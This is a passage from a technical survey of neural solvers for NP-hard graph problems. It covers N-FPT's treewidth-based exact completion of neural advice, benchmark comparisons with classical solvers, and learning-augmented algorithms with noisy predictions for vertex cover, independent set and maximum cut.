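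The method also needs a valid solution to start from. Feng and colleagues tested two learned versions, each freeing 20% of the variables at a time, on the problem of choosing a given number of facilities and assigning clients to them without exceeding any facility's capacity. The learned versions had average gaps of about 81% on the easy instances, and neither found a valid solution to any hard instance within its time and memory limits. A classical heuristic had gaps of 0.5% on the easy instances and 0.3% on the hard ones. The hard instances have more than 10,000 possible facilities, so the failures on them are weak evidence of how well the networks choose which variables to free.

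A learned solver can also give up exactness by keeping only one side of each split. Brusca, Quaedvlieg and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Independent Set*, start from an exact rule. For any vertex u with at least one neighbour, delete either u or its neighbours, and at least one of the two resulting graphs still contains a largest independent set of the original. An exact algorithm would explore both graphs, which can take exponential time. Brusca and colleagues train a network to predict which graph has the larger independent set, and discard the other. This takes at most one comparison per vertex, but a single wrong prediction can lose the maximum. If the first vertex is v and the network picks the graph without v's neighbours, the solver again ends with two vertices instead of three.

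The result is provably always optimal if the network's comparisons agree perfectly with the average results of the algorithm that uses them. Training aims for this consistency by labelling pairs of graphs with the algorithm's own output, but nothing ensures that training achieves it.

### Reductions and guided tree search

Reductions also shrink the problem, but with a proof that at least one optimal solution remains. For example, when searching for a maximum independent set, we can delete a vertex w if it has a neighbour u whose other neighbours are all neighbours of w too. This is safe because replacing w with u in any independent set that contains w gives another independent set of the same size.

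In the eight-vertex graph, this rule deletes all but one of the clique members, because they have the same neighbours. Vertices a, b and c then have degree 2, while v and the remaining clique member have degree 3. Degree greedy now takes a, b and c, which is the optimum, so the reduction has corrected greedy's mistake without any training.

Programs that combine networks with reductions need careful testing. Li, Chen and Koltun used both in *Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search* (2018). Their graph network produces several maps of how likely each vertex is to belong to the independent set. Following one map, the program adds the most likely vertices until a conflict arises, then runs the network again on the remaining graph. Each map leads to a different branch of the search tree. The program also applies reductions and local search from classical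 solvers. It usually stops before exploring the whole tree, so it is a heuristic even though the reductions are exact.

Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, rebuilt the program and found that it did about as well when they replaced the network's output with random numbers. They concluded that the network had learned nothing useful about the solutions and that the program depended on classical techniques such as reductions. They could not reproduce the original results, and classical solvers often found solutions of similar quality faster. They also found that the network in LwD, the reinforcement-learning solver, did matter, so the conclusion does not apply to every learned solver for independent set.

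Networks can instead help apply the reductions themselves. Some powerful rules are so slow to check that solvers leave them out. Großmann, Langedal and Schulz (2024) trained graph networks to predict where such rules would succeed, for the version of the problem with weighted vertices. Their program, LearnAndReduce, checks the rules only at those places. If a prediction is wrong, the program wastes a check or misses a chance to shrink the graph. It changes the graph only after checking that a rule applies, so an optimal solution always remains.

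### How much does the network add?

Feng and colleagues compared two learned solvers with the classical methods those solvers build on. The table shows average gaps on the easy instances in FrontierCO. Facility location involves deciding which facilities to open and which customers each should serve, at the lowest total cost.

| Problem | Without the network | With the network | Best classical solver tested |
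|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | SCIP: 6.50% | SCIP with learned branching: 3.22% | Gurobi: 0.00% |
| TSP | 2-opt: 20.09% | DIFUSCO with 2-opt: 4.19% | LKH-3: 0.03% |

The learned branching rule from Gasse and colleagues halved SCIP's gap, but switching to Gurobi eliminated it. Gurobi took about five minutes on average, while SCIP with the network used almost the full hour. For the TSP, DIFUSCO removed about four fifths of the gap that 2-opt leaves. Some of this improvement may be due to extra computation, since DIFUSCO ran for about nine minutes on average with a GPU, and Feng and colleagues do not give a running time for 2-opt. They conclude that networks can improve relatively weak methods, but that it is unclear whether they can improve strong ones.

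On hard facility-location instances, the same learned rule and two other branching rules all had an average gap of 55.35%, with the same spread between instances, which suggests that branching had little influence on the search. SCIP may have spent most of the hour on the first LP and its cuts, before branching could make a difference. These instances have 2,000 facilities and 2,000 customers, whereas studies of learned branching typically use at most 100 facilities and 400 customers. Gurobi's gap was 0.01%, but the reference solutions came from a two-hour Gurobi run, so this figure does not show how close it was to the true optimum.

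## How can a parameterised algorithm complete a neural solution?

After a solver fixes some variables using a prediction, the remaining problem may still take exponential time to solve. A parameterised algorithm can be used to choose which decisions to take from the network, so that a fast exact algorithm can make the rest. Li, Chen and Guo introduced such a design, called N-FPT ("neural fixed-parameter tractable"), in November 2025 and have since revised it.

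### Fixed-parameter tractability

The number of vertices is a poor guide to how hard a graph is. For independent set, a tree with a million vertices is easy, while a dense random graph with a few thousand can be very hard. Parameterised algorithms therefore measure running time with a second number k, the parameter, which describes some other feature of the instance. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time

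$$f(k) \cdot n^{c}$$

where f can be any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f usually grows exponentially, but if k is small the algorithm can handle very large graphs.

Vertex cover is a simple example, where k is the number of vertices allowed in the cover. The algorithm picks any uncovered edge. One of its two endpoints must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries each in a separate branch and repeats until the cover has k vertices. This gives at most 2^k branches, each of which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. For k = 20, there are at most about a million branches, however large the graph is. A brute-force search of a graph with 1,000 vertices would have to check more than 10^41 sets of 20 vertices.

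N-FPT uses treewidth as its parameter. A tree decomposition arranges groups of a graph's vertices, called bags, in a tree. Every vertex must be in at least one bag, both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width among its tree decompositions. Trees have treewidth 1 because two vertices per bag are enough.

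The eight-vertex graph on which degree greedy fails, with clique members p, q, r and s, has a tree decomposition of width 5. Its bags, in a row, are {v, a, p, q, r, s}, {v, b, p, q, r, s} and {v, c, p, q, r, s}. No decomposition is narrower. Merging the adjacent vertices v and a produces a vertex that forms a clique of six with b, p, q, r and s. Some bag must contain that whole clique, so the merged graph has treewidth at least 5. Merging the ends of an edge never increases the treewidth, so the original graph's treewidth is also at least 5.

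### Dynamic programming over bags

Dynamic programming solves a problem by solving small parts and storing the results. With a tree decomposition, it starts at the outermost bags and works towards one bag chosen as the root. For each bag X_t and each independent subset S of that bag, it stores a number C_t(S). This is the size of the largest independent set in the part of the graph covered by X_t and the bags below it, if S is exactly what the set contains from X_t. The recurrence is

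$$C_t(S) = |S| + \sum_{j} \Big( \max_{S'} C_j(S') - |S \cap X_j| \Big)$$

where the sum runs over the bags j directly below t. The maximum runs over the independent subsets S′ of X_j that agree with S on every vertex the two bags share. The subtraction prevents the algorithm from counting shared vertices twice.

The branches below t interact only through X_t. If a vertex appears in the branch of a child j but not in X_t, all the bags containing it are in that branch, and so are all its edges. So once the algorithm has fixed the choices in X_t, it can solve each branch separately.

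Removing the clique from the eight-vertex graph leaves a star, with v in the centre and edges to a, b and c. Its bags are {v, a}, {v, b} and {v, c}, with {v, a} as the root and the other two below it. If S = {a}, each lower bag adds its own leaf, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If S = {v}, neither lower bag can add a leaf, so the total is 1 + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) = 1. If S is empty, the total is 2. The optimum for the star is therefore 3.

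A bag of w + 1 vertices has up to 2^(w+1) subsets, so the running time grows exponentially with the width but only linearly with the number of bags. *Taming Treewidth DP with Modulators* (Li, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the real examples of a power network with treewidth 10, which needs at most 2,048 entries per bag and is easy to handle, and a road network with treewidth 50, which could need more than two quadrillion.

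The method also works for problems other than independent set. By Courcelle's theorem, an algorithm can check any graph property expressible in monadic second-order logic in linear time, as long as the treewidth stays below a fixed bound. These properties include whether a graph can be coloured with three colours and whether it has a route that visits every vertex exactly once. But the constant factor in the running time usually grows exponentially with the treewidth, or faster.

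### How N-FPT divides the work

Most graphs used to test neural solvers have a treewidth too large for this algorithm. N-FPT therefore looks for a modulator, a set of vertices whose removal reduces the treewidth to a chosen target η. It keeps the network's decisions on the modulator and computes the decisions on the remaining vertices exactly.

The first step is to build a tree decomposition with a heuristic that repeatedly takes a vertex of smallest degree, makes a bag from it and its neighbours, joins those neighbours to one another, and deletes the vertex.

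N-FPT then finds the smallest set of vertices to remove so that every bag is small enough. It solves the integer program

$$\min \sum_{v} z_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in X_t} (1 - z_v) \le \eta + 1 \ \text{ for every bag } X_t$$

where z_v is 1 if v belongs to the modulator and 0 otherwise. What remains of the bags is a valid decomposition of the remaining graph, because removing a vertex from all its bags does not separate the ends of any other edge or disconnect the bags of any other vertex. Li, Chen and Guo use η = 10 for independent set and vertex cover and η = 6 for maximum cut.

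Next, the neural solver produces a complete valid solution. N-FPT keeps only the solver's decisions on the modulator, which serve as advice. For independent set, it also excludes every neighbour of a selected modulator vertex. For vertex cover, it includes every neighbour of an unselected modulator vertex. Maximum cut needs no such rule because any vertex may go on either side. Dynamic programming then finds the best choices for the vertices outside the modulator.

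With η = 10, N-FPT would solve the eight-vertex graph exactly without any advice. With η = 1 and the clique as the modulator, the star remains and the result depends on the advice. If the network returns {v, p}, the advice selects p and excludes q, r and s. Since p has edges to a, b and c, only v can be added, so the best completion is again {v, p}, with two vertices. If the advice instead excludes the whole clique, all the star's vertices are available and dynamic programming finds the optimum, {a, b, c}.

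The modulator is the smallest only for the decomposition in use. On this graph, the degree heuristic starts with v, the same vertex that misleads degree greedy. It then joins a, b and c to one another, producing a bag of seven vertices and a width of 6 instead of 5. Reducing this decomposition to width 1 requires removing five vertices, although removing the four clique members is enough for the original graph.

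### What N-FPT guarantees

Let a be the advice and V(a) the size of the largest independent set that agrees with a on the modulator. N-FPT has three guarantees, all with short proofs.

N-FPT always returns a solution of size V(a). Once the modulator's decisions are fixed, the remaining choices are in a graph of treewidth at most η, and dynamic programming covers every valid combination of them. The resulting tables also serve as a proof that no solution compatible with the advice is larger.

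N-FPT never returns a worse solution than the network's own. The advice came from the network's solution, so that solution agrees with the advice and is one of the candidates. If a better solution also agrees with the advice, N-FPT finds one.

Finally, N-FPT returns a global optimum if the advice is perfect, meaning that it matches some optimal solution on the modulator, because that solution is then one of the candidates. This holds even if the network is wrong about every other vertex.

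These guarantees suggest a way to split a neural solver's shortfall into two parts. If the network returns a set of size |S| and the optimum is OPT, then

$$\text{OPT} - |S| = \underbrace{\big(\text{OPT} - V(a)\big)}_{\text{advice regret}} + \underbrace{\big(V(a) - |S|\big)}_{\text{completion loss}}$$

N-FPT removes the completion loss but does not change the advice regret. On the eight-vertex graph, the answer {v, p} has an advice regret of one and no completion loss. If a network returned {a, b} instead, it would have no advice regret and a completion loss of one, and N-FPT would remove that loss by adding c.

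N-FPT's certificate therefore covers only solutions that follow the advice. It proves that no solution containing p and none of the other clique members has more than two vertices, but it does not bound the optimum. In Semidoc's larger versions of this graph, the same kind of advice still leads to a certified value of 2, however large the optimum is, so N-FPT has no approximation ratio that holds for all advice.

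### Trying every assignment

Running the completion for every possible assignment to the modulator would remove the need for good advice. One of the assignments must match an optimal solution, so the best result is optimal. In the example, the clique has 16 assignments, and the five valid ones either leave out every member or select exactly one. Completing these gives values of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which proves that the optimum is 3.

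The cost doubles with each vertex in the modulator. Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *On finding minimal w-cutset*, study this exact method for a broader class of problems, using the name "w-cutset" for a modulator. Its memory use is exponential only in the target width, but its time is exponential in the target width plus the size of the modulator. They also prove that

$$\text{treewidth} \le |M| + \eta$$

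for any modulator M to width η. The proof takes a narrow decomposition of the remaining graph and adds all of M to every bag. For the eight-vertex graph and its clique, the two sides are equal, at 5 = 4 + 1. The inequality means that trying every assignment saves memory compared with ordinary dynamic programming on the whole graph, but does not improve the exponent of the time bound. Any large saving in time has to come from skipping assignments, and N-FPT skips all but one.

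*Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks* (2011) describes a related method for calculating probabilities, which samples values for the variables in the cutset and handles the other variables exactly. The method resembles N-FPT without a trained network.

### Improving the advice

N-FPT cannot correct bad advice, so Li, Chen and Guo added two ways to improve it. Both use a GFlowNet policy based on LTFT, the solver that often behaves like degree greedy.

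The first, NIC-FPT, draws 20 solutions and fixes every vertex that appears in more than 16 of them. Two neighbours can never both be fixed, because no independent set contains both, so their counts add up to at most 20. The policy then draws 20 more solutions that include the fixed vertices. After four such rounds, a fifth completes the solution and supplies the advice.

In an earlier version of the experiments, agreement and completion together raised the average size of the independent set from 133.96 to 136.95 on sparse random graphs of about 750 vertices. But this takes about 100 runs of the policy per answer, in five rounds of 20 samples. Keeping the best of only 20 ordinary runs gave a larger average, 137.53.

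The second variant, NRD-FPT, is meant to make the samples more varied. It starts from a complete solution, makes each selected vertex undecided again with probability 0.8, and lets the policy fill the gaps. It repeats this four times and uses the final solution as advice. This partly compensates for the fact that a non-backtracking policy cannot undo its choices. On the eight-vertex graph, a policy that has reached {v, p} can escape only if both vertices become undecided, which has a 64% chance of happening in each round, because either vertex alone rules out a, b and c.

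Deferral can also undo good choices. N-FPT's result is never worse than the solution that supplied its advice, but with deferral that solution is the last one, which may not be the best. In the earlier experiments, deferral lowered the best-of-20 average on large, dense random graphs from 74.16 to 73.84. Completing every intermediate solution and keeping the best would prevent such losses, but would take more computation.

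### How much does completion add?

On random regular graphs with 800 to 900 vertices of degree 6, the best of the policy's 20 independent sets averaged 294.48 vertices. Completion raised this to 294.51, or about one extra vertex per 33 graphs. NRD-FPT, which combines deferral with completion, reached 296.70, and KaMIS reached 299.97. Completion alone closed about 0.5% of the gap to KaMIS, while NRD-FPT closed about 40%.

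The earlier version also tested deferral without completion, so its results show what each part contributes. The table gives its best-of-20 averages for several kinds of graph, alongside the best solutions Gurobi found in ten minutes on one processor thread.

| Problem and graphs | Policy | With completion | With deferral | With both | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, regular, degree 6, 800 to 900 vertices | 290.55 | 290.63 | 293.88 | 293.90 | 289.90 |
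| Independent set, small-world, 700 to 800 vertices | 125.06 | 126.30 | 127.52 | 128.32 | 133.79 |
| Independent set, sparse with hubs, 1,000 to 1,200 vertices | 601.51 | 601.52 | 601.54 | 601.54 | 601.55 |
| Maximum cut, regular, degree 6, 800 to 900 vertices | 1,963.73 | 1,986.51 | 1,997.87 | 2,007.57 | 2,006.15 |
| Maximum cut, regular, degree 16, 1,000 to 1,200 vertices | 5,804.41 | 5,830.97 | 5,877.23 | 5,894.62 | 6,006.83 |

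On regular graphs, nearly all the improvement in independent sets came from deferral. Some of this improvement may be due to extra runs, since each of the 20 samples goes through five rounds. A fairer baseline would be the best of 100 ordinary samples.

On graphs of this type, KaMIS found sets about ten vertices larger than Gurobi's, so beating Gurobi in the first row also doesn't show that the policy's solutions are excellent.

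In small-world graphs, vertices form a ring with edges to their nearest neighbours, and a tenth of the edges are then redirected at random. The policy fell 8.73 vertices short of Gurobi on these graphs. Completion added more here, but it recovered only 1.24 of those vertices, so most of the shortfall was advice regret.

For maximum cut, completion gained 23 edges on the sparser regular graphs, about 1.2% of the cut, or 3.3% on Boettcher's scale, which counts only the gain over a random partition. Deferral still gained more than completion, but the two worked well together. With both, the policy slightly surpassed Gurobi on these graphs but remained about 2% behind on the denser ones.

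Completion also takes time. For the sparse regular graphs in the first row, the exact part took 147 seconds per dataset and the network took 96 seconds. For the large, sparse graphs with hubs, the exact part took 1,335 seconds, five times as long as the network, and raised the average by 0.01 vertices. Gurobi reached 601.55 on those graphs within its first minute.

Li, Chen and Guo also tested whether the method helps a policy transfer to unfamiliar graphs. A policy trained on small, sparse graphs did well on larger sparse graphs of the same family, but much worse on dense ones. With deferral and completion, it recovered most of the loss and sometimes did better than a policy trained on the dense graphs. The gains were even larger between graph families, although policies trained on regular graphs transferred less well than others. The policies trained on the target graphs did not use deferral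 and completion, so these comparisons show that the whole method can make up for a mismatch in training, but not that the mismatch no longer matters.

### Large modulators leave little to complete

One likely reason for the small gains on regular graphs is that their modulators have to be large. A modulator needs at least as many vertices as the treewidth minus η, by Bidyuk and Dechter's inequality. *On the tree-depth of Random Graphs* (2011) proves that the treewidth of random regular graphs of any fixed degree from 3 upwards grows in proportion to the number of vertices. *Treewidth of Erdös-Rényi Random Graphs, Random Intersection Graphs, and Scale-Free Random Graphs* (Gao, 2009) proves the same for random graphs with more than 1.073 edges per vertex, and for graphs with hubs in which each new vertex attaches to more than 12 others. The network therefore has to decide at least a fixed share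 of the vertices in all these families, however large the graph is.

For regular graphs of degree 6, counting edges gives an idea of the share. Suppose that removing m of the n vertices leaves a forest, which has treewidth 1. The graph has 3n edges, and removing m vertices deletes at most 6m of them. A forest on the other n − m vertices has fewer than n − m edges, so

$$3n - 6m < n - m, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m > \tfrac{2}{5}\,n$$

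For 848 vertices, the average in these tests, this means a modulator of at least 340.

A target width of 10 instead of 1 allows a smaller modulator, but on very large random regular graphs the saving is a negligible share of the vertices. Removing a few more vertices breaks any large graph of small treewidth into small pieces. *Dismantling sparse random graphs* (2007) shows that the number of vertices one must remove to do this hardly depends on how small the pieces have to be. Small pieces of a large random regular graph also contain very few cycles, so they are almost a forest. At 848 vertices the saving could still be substantial, so 40% is only a rough guide.

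The network's choices also settle many decisions outside the modulator. If the modulator has 40% of the vertices, each vertex outside it has on average at least four of its six neighbours inside. The best independent sets contain about 35% of all vertices. If the network selects modulator vertices at that rate, and independently, the chance that none of four neighbours is selected is 0.65^4, or about 18%. Dynamic programming would then have a choice for only about a tenth of all vertices. The network's selections are not actually independent, but the estimate shows why even a perfect completion may find little to improve.

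This may also explain why completion helps more with maximum cut. Advice on one vertex does not force its neighbours onto either side, so the algorithm can still choose a side for every vertex outside the modulator.

The running-time bound for the completion does not include the time needed to find the modulator. Bidyuk and Dechter proved that finding a smallest modulator on a given tree decomposition is NP-complete when the target width is part of the input. Li and colleagues give the same result for their version of the problem. N-FPT's decomposition and integer program together take about one second per graph in practice, but no polynomial bound covers all graphs.

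Bidyuk and Dechter's greedy algorithm avoids this problem if a larger modulator is acceptable. It repeatedly removes the vertex that appears in the most oversized bags. The resulting modulator is at most about 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest possible one, where m is the largest number of oversized bags that share a vertex. Every step would then run in polynomial time for fixed η, though the network would have to decide more vertices.

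### Completion with other heuristics

Advice need not come from a trained policy. In *Taming Treewidth DP with Modulators*, Li and colleagues apply the same completion to advice from evolutionary search, greedy algorithms and a simple graph network.

The evolutionary search keeps one assignment, changes it at random, and accepts the change if the result is at least as good. The ordinary version searches over the whole graph, while the new version changes only the assignment on the modulator and uses dynamic programming to find the value of each assignment. With 3,000 steps instead of a million, the new version found larger independent sets on seven of eight real-world graphs. On a graph of 841 vertices, the average size rose from 273 to 300, matching Gurobi's result, and the time to find the best solution fell from 604 seconds to 17.

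On the eighth graph, the ordinary search did slightly better, averaging 40.2 vertices compared with at most 40.1. This is consistent with the guarantee that completion never makes a solution worse, because the guarantee applies only to a solution and the completion of its own advice, and the two searches explored different assignments.

Raising the target width η can improve the best solution found but delay finding it. On one graph of 307 vertices, raising η from 5 to 9 made the modulator smaller and increased the average independent set from 81.6 to 82.4 vertices, but the time until the search found its best solution rose from 25 to 100 seconds.

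Li and colleagues ran harder tests on random graphs of about 2,235 vertices. Degree greedy found independent sets averaging 760.5 vertices in 0.4 seconds, and completion raised this to 767.6 in 25 seconds. When they used several slightly randomised greedy runs to choose the advice, the average was 778.4 in 32 seconds. Gurobi took ten minutes to reach 777.0 with its default settings and 781.6 with settings that favour good solutions. All methods used one processor thread. The comparison does not include KaMIS, the stronger reference for independent sets.

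The vertex-cover results depend heavily on the original heuristic. On the same graphs, completing the output of a greedy vertex-cover rule produced covers that averaged at least 1,494 vertices. Without completion, plain degree greedy finds an independent set in under a second, and the vertices outside it form a smaller cover of about 1,475. The vertices outside the best completed independent sets would form a cover of about 1,457, slightly better than Gurobi's default result of 1,458 after ten minutes.

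The experiments with a graph network also suggest a way to save training time. The network was trained separately on each graph for 10,000 steps, with a loss like the one Schuetz and colleagues use. Its labels for the modulator almost stopped changing very early, while the loss kept falling. Once those labels are fixed, so is V(a), and more training can only reduce the completion loss, which dynamic programming removes anyway. Li and colleagues therefore propose stopping when the modulator's labels become stable. Stable labels can still be wrong, so meeting this criterion doesn't guarantee that the network's advice is good.

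### Learning from the first harmful decision

The exact algorithm can also help during training. Once the undecided part of the graph is narrow enough, dynamic programming can identify which decision caused a poor result, whereas a reward at the end of a run does not.

Let V₀ be the best value still reachable when exact completion first becomes practical. Each later decision by the policy can only remove possible completions, so the best reachable value never rises. The first decision that lowers it is the first harmful one, and the stored tables show which alternatives at that point would have kept V₀ reachable.

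The eight-vertex graph is narrow enough to solve from the beginning, which gives V₀ = 3. If the policy picks v, the best reachable value falls to 2, while a, b or c would have kept it at 3. If the policy then picks p, the value stays at 2, so the second choice does no harm.

One exact computation can guide many runs from the same partial solution, even if the policy has never found the optimal completion from there and so no sampled run could serve as a good example.

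Li, Chen and Guo trained a completion model with this feedback and compared it with reinforcement learning alone. The model reached an optimal completion more often in all twelve comparisons, by up to 33.5 percentage points. After training, the model does not need the exact algorithm, but its answers have no certificate without that algorithm.

An optimal completion here means the best one from the given starting point, so if an earlier decision has ruled out the global optimum, the feedback targets the best remaining solution. On graphs of large treewidth, the policy has to make many decisions before the exact algorithm can take over, and those decisions get no such feedback. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that good solutions depart from greedy choices mainly at the start. If so, these early decisions may be the ones that need the feedback most.

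## What can be guaranteed when the prediction may be wrong?

N-FPT returns an optimal solution if the network's advice is perfect, but it has no approximation ratio if the advice is bad. Algorithms with predictions, also called learning-augmented algorithms, are designed to benefit from good predictions and keep a worst-case guarantee with bad ones. The predictions can come from a neural solver.

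Most of the early successes were with online problems, where an algorithm has to act before it receives the whole input. In caching, for example, a program decides which data to keep in fast memory before the next requests arrive. A prediction of those requests supplies missing information. An algorithm for an NP-hard graph problem already has the whole graph and is limited only by computing time, so it is less obvious what a prediction can add.

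### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Suppose an algorithm for a minimisation problem receives a prediction with error η, which is zero if the prediction matches an optimal solution. Let ALG be the cost of its answer and OPT the lowest possible cost. The algorithm is c-consistent and r-robust if

$$\text{ALG} \le c \cdot \text{OPT} \ \text{ when } \eta = 0, \qquad \text{ALG} \le r \cdot \text{OPT} \ \text{ for every prediction}$$

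*Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (2026) describes the trade-off between these two numbers as the standard way to judge such algorithms. A third property, smoothness, requires the guarantee to decline gradually as the error grows:

$$\text{ALG} \le \big(c + f(\eta)\big) \cdot \text{OPT}$$

where f(0) = 0 and f has no sudden jumps. Without smoothness, a single wrong vertex could cancel the whole benefit of a prediction. For maximisation problems the inequalities point the other way and the ratios are at most 1.

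### Running both and keeping the better answer

The simplest robust design runs the neural solver and an approximation algorithm on the same instance, checks that the network's answer is valid, and returns the better of the two. If the network's answer costs q times the optimum and the approximation algorithm has a ratio of ρ, then

$$\text{ALG} \le \min(q, \rho) \cdot \text{OPT}$$

The combination is 1-consistent and ρ-robust, and takes as long as running both programs. The table lists the guarantees that remain if the network fails completely.

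| Problem | Guarantee from the approximation algorithm |
|---|---|
| Vertex cover | At most 2 times the smallest cover |
| Maximum cut | At least 0.878 of the maximum, on average |
| TSP in which a detour is never shorter than the direct road | At most 3/2 − 10⁻³⁶ times the shortest tour |
| TSP in which distances count the edges on a shortest path in a graph | At most 89/64, or about 1.39, times the shortest tour |
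| Independent set, at most Δ neighbours per vertex | At least 3/(Δ+2) of the largest set |
| Independent set on general graphs | Almost nothing |

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives direct proofs that, if P ≠ NP, the guarantees in the first two rows are the best possible, even for unweighted graphs. The ratio for tours can probably be lowered. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) recounts that Christofides and Serdyukov independently reached 3/2 in 1976, and that Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan first lowered it in 2020, by 10⁻³⁶. Klein expects the true limit to be 4/3. The figure 89/64 comes from *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (2026).

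For independent set, the guarantee comes from the degree-greedy algorithm and weakens quickly as vertices have more neighbours. With at most 6 neighbours per vertex, greedy finds at least 37.5% of the optimum, but with 100 this falls to about 3%. On general graphs, Boppana and Halldórsson's algorithm comes within a factor of about n/log² n of the optimum (Braverman, Dharangutte and colleagues, 2024, *Learning-augmented Maximum Independent Set*). For a million vertices, that is about one five-thousandth of the optimum, ignoring a constant factor.

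The approximation algorithm can also give a tighter bound on the network's answer than the general ratio does. In the eight-vertex graph on which degree greedy fails, with clique members p, q, r and s, suppose the matching algorithm for vertex cover picks the edges v–a, b–p, c–q and r–s. Its own cover then contains all eight vertices, but the four edges share no endpoints, so every cover needs at least four vertices. If the network returns the smallest cover, which consists of v and the clique, the matching therefore guarantees that this five-vertex cover is at most 5/4 times the minimum size.

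However, this design wastes predictions that are nearly right. If the network predicts v, p, q and r but misses s, the edges from s to a, b and c are uncovered, so the program discards the prediction and returns all eight vertices.

### Repairing a predicted vertex cover

Antoniadis, Eliáš and colleagues (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization with Predictions*, use such predictions for a broad class of selection problems, in which the task is to choose a set of items with the lowest or highest total weight. For vertex cover, let η⁺ be the number of vertices that the prediction wrongly includes and η⁻ the number that it misses. Their algorithm has a ratio of

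$$1 + \frac{\eta^{+} + \eta^{-}}{\text{OPT}}$$

For unweighted graphs, a simple algorithm achieves this bound. It puts every predicted vertex in the cover, then runs the matching algorithm on the edges that remain uncovered. The η⁻ missing vertices would cover all of those edges, so the matching algorithm adds at most 2η⁻ vertices. The prediction contains OPT + η⁺ − η⁻ vertices, so the total is at most OPT + η⁺ + η⁻.

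In the example with s missing, the matching algorithm picks one of the three uncovered edges and adds both ends, say s and a. The cover then has six vertices, one more than the optimum, which is the most the bound allows. If the errors outnumber the vertices in the smallest cover, the ratio rises above 2, but also running the ordinary matching algorithm and using the smaller cover keeps it at 2.

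This guarantee weakens gradually as errors increase, and it holds for any pattern of errors, but it is useful only when the errors are few compared with the size of the smallest cover. In a star graph, where one hub is joined to 1,000 other vertices, the hub alone is the smallest cover. A predictor that is right 60% of the time on each vertex wrongly includes about 400 vertices, so the bound is around 400 times the optimum. To get useful guarantees from predictions this weak, researchers have had to make assumptions about how the errors arise.

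### Independent sets from weak predictions

Braverman and colleagues assume an oracle that answers, for each vertex, whether it belongs to one particular maximum independent set I*. Each answer is right with probability 1/2 + ε, independently of the others. With ε = 0.1, 40% of the answers are wrong on average, and the vertices marked "yes" usually include many adjacent pairs.

Their algorithm ignores the answer for a vertex itself and counts the "yes" answers among its neighbours. A vertex in I* has no neighbours in I*, so every "yes" among them is a mistake. If a vertex has d neighbours, k of which are in I*, the expected number of "yes" answers is

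$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right) d + 2\varepsilon k$$

For example, a vertex might have 10,000 neighbours, with ε = 0.1. If the vertex is in I*, the expected count is 4,000, and chance typically shifts the count by about 50. If 1,000 of its neighbours are in I*, the expected count is 4,200, which is clearly too high for a vertex in I*.

The algorithm deletes vertices whose counts are too high. Each remaining vertex outside I* then has at most about √(Δ ln n)/ε neighbours in I*, where Δ is the largest degree. Adding vertices greedily therefore excludes at most that many members of I* per choice. With high probability, the resulting set I satisfies

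$$|I| \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{12\sqrt{\Delta \ln n}}\, |I^*|$$

The square root makes this better than degree greedy's guarantee when Δ is large enough, but the constants make that threshold high. On a graph with a million vertices and ε = 0.25, the bound beats (Δ+2)/3 only if some vertex has more than about 286,000 neighbours. With ε = 0.1, it never does on a graph of that size. The algorithm may do better than its bound in practice, but Braverman and colleagues report no experiments.

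A much stronger guarantee holds if the oracle's errors are independent even across repeated queries of the same vertex. The algorithm may need thousands of queries per vertex at ε = 0.1, but it then finds an independent set at least 96% as large as the optimum, with any chosen probability below 1. It uses the repeated queries to remove nearly all vertices outside I*. The few that survive form a vertex cover of the remaining graph, so the matching algorithm finds a cover at most twice as large. That cover is still small enough that deleting it leaves a large independent set.

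### Maximum cut from noisy labels

*Max-Cut with ε-Accurate Predictions* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every vertex comes with a label of +1 or −1 predicting its side of one particular maximum cut. Each label is right with probability 1/2 + ε, and the errors need only be pairwise independent, meaning that an error at one vertex does not change the chance of an error at any other single vertex.

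Simply following the labels does badly. The labels separate the ends of an edge in the optimal cut if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\varepsilon\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\varepsilon^2$$

For ε = 0.1 this is 52%, far below the 0.878 available without predictions.

But many weak labels together can be informative. A vertex should be on the opposite side from most of its neighbours, so its best side depends on the sum of their true labels. Each predicted label averages 2ε times the true one, so adding the predicted labels and dividing by 2ε gives an estimate of that sum. With 10,000 neighbours and ε = 0.1, the typical error is about 500, or 5% of the number of neighbours.

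These estimates also make the problem easier to solve. The size of a cut depends on products of the labels at the two ends of each edge. The objective becomes linear once the algorithm replaces the sum of the labels of each vertex's neighbours with its estimate. A linear program can then choose fractional labels that agree with the estimates, and random rounding turns these labels into a cut. If most vertices have far more than 1/ε² neighbours, the result is close to optimal.

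For graphs in which most vertices have fewer neighbours, Cohen-Addad and colleagues do not use the predictions at all. They use a classical algorithm that beats 0.878 by an amount proportional to about 1/d² when no vertex has more than d neighbours. Since d is about 1/ε² at the boundary between the two cases, the overall guarantee is

$$0.878 + \tilde{\Omega}(\varepsilon^4)$$

where the last term means at least a constant times ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, ε⁴ is only 0.0001. The theorem proves that weak predictions can break the barrier, but the guaranteed improvement is tiny on graphs with few edges.

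Labels that are sometimes missing but never wrong are more useful. If each vertex reveals its true side with probability ε, the guarantee is about

$$0.858 + 0.142\,(2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2)$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one end of an edge is known. The algorithm cuts such edges at the rate given by the semidefinite program, without the usual rounding loss. This requires a different rounding method, which guarantees only 0.858 of the maximum when no labels are known. The guarantee exceeds that of Goemans and Williamson's algorithm once roughly 7% to 8% of the labels are known, and reaches 96% of the maximum when half are known.

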